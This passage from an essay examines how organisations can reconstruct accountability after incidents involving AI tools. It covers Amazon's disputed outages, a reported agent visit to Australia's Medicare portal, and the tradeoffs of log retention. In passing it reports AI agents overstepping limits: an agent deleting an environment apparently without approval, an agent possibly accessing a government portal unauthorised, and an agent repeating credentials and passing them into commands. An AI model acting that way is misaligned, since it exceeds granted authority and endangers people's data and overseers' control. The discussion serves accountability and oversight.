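The Financial Times also reported a second incident involving AI tools. Amazon calls the claim that this incident affected AWS "entirely false", and a spokesperson told GeekWire that it happened elsewhere in the company.

Both accounts of the December interruption could be true. The agent may have decided to delete the environment, and a misconfigured role may have allowed it to. An investigator could confirm the deletion from an action log, and could confirm from the role's settings that the software permitted it. But to judge whose error it was, the investigator would also need to know who granted the role and whether anyone had authorised the agent to work without approval.

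The other dispute concerns Amazon's shopping site, which had four high-severity incidents in one week in March 2026, according to the Financial Times. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) relays that the newspaper saw two versions of an internal document. The first named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents, but someone deleted those words before the meeting to discuss the incidents. The Financial Times also reported a new rule that junior and mid-level engineers need a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes, as quoted in The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*.

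Amazon denies introducing any such approval rule, and Rogelberg (2026), in *Proceed with caution*, reports that it also gave Fortune this denial. In its own statement, Amazon maintains that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon nevertheless considers the cause "unrelated to AI", because its systems had let a user's mistake do more damage than they should have. Quinn (2026), in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, dates Amazon's two statements to about 20 February and 11 March.

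Whether the wiki incident was "AI-related" depends largely on how that term is defined. The wiki, the tool, the engineer and the weak safeguards all seem to have contributed, and a good incident record would list all four. The approval rule is a question of fact that a dated copy of the policy could settle. The deleted words are harder to interpret, because whoever removed them may have been hiding an embarrassing finding or correcting a mistake. A version history that included the reason for the edit would help to distinguish the two.

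A disputed account can become accepted. The OECD's *AI-Assisted Code Changes Cause Major Outages at Amazon* (2026), an incident database entry marked as AI-generated, presents AI's role in causing the outages as fact and lists AWS among the affected services. An auditor who relied on it would repeat one side of the dispute.

A case involving Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, shows why it matters how long access logs are kept. In September 2026 the Australian government received a report that an OpenAI agent had accessed a Medicare portal in June. An operator that deleted its logs after 60 days could not have checked such a report against them. The portal operator's logs can show which account connected and what it opened, but the agent's developer is more likely to know what task the agent had been given and by whom. Investigators would need both organisations' records,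 and the approvals behind them, to establish whether anyone had authorised the access.

Outsiders can sometimes carry out such a reconstruction, as METR did in its review of the Hugging Face incident.

### How much to keep

The retailer could store everything cheaply. If each request takes 200 kilobytes, 10,000 requests a day add up to about 370 gigabytes in six months, which fits on a laptop. Khan and K S reduced 76 megabytes of raw logs to a 15-megabyte ledger and verified it in a third of a second.

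Staff time is more expensive. If clerks spend 30 seconds writing a reason for each of their 1,200 daily reviews, the desk needs another ten hours of work a day, or two more clerks. Choosing a reason from a list might take five seconds and would add only 100 minutes. The retailer could also ask for a written reason only when a clerk refuses a refund that the model rated as likely to be due, as happened with the boots.

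Privacy is a stronger reason to keep less. In the Soei study, 1,326 raw records from 16 of the 45 sessions contained what looked like passwords or other credentials. The agent had repeated some of them in its own messages and passed others into commands. Customers' messages to the refund desk may contain bank details or mention an illness. The desk's records also show how long each clerk spent on each request, which a manager could easily use for surveillance.

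A filter removes credentials before they are stored in Soei's ledger, which also leaves out all messages, commands and file contents. With such a ledger, the retailer could prove that the clerk refused the refund at 10:40 but not what was on the screen, which is what cleared the clerk. A reasonable compromise is to keep two sets of records. The retailer could keep the ledger, without any content, for years. It could put messages and copies of screens in a restricted store and delete them once the period for most complaints has passed. Later complaints would then be harder to resolve, but fewer people's details would be at risk.

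Fuller records can also become less honest. A clerk who must tick "delivery record checked" 52 times a day will soon tick it without checking, and managers who expect to be sued may leave their doubts out of the minutes. Automatic records help a little, because software can log whether the clerk opened the delivery record, but not whether the clerk read it. Reviewing incidents routinely may also help, because a review then doesn't imply that somebody is in trouble. Amazon describes a long-standing "Correction of Error" process that covers incidents whether or not they affected customers.

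The retailer can look for gaps in its records before a customer complains. Each quarter, the risk analyst could pick ten old decisions at random and ask a colleague from another department to fill in the eight rows of the table for each one. If the colleague can't tell from the records what a clerk saw, the desk can fix that gap.
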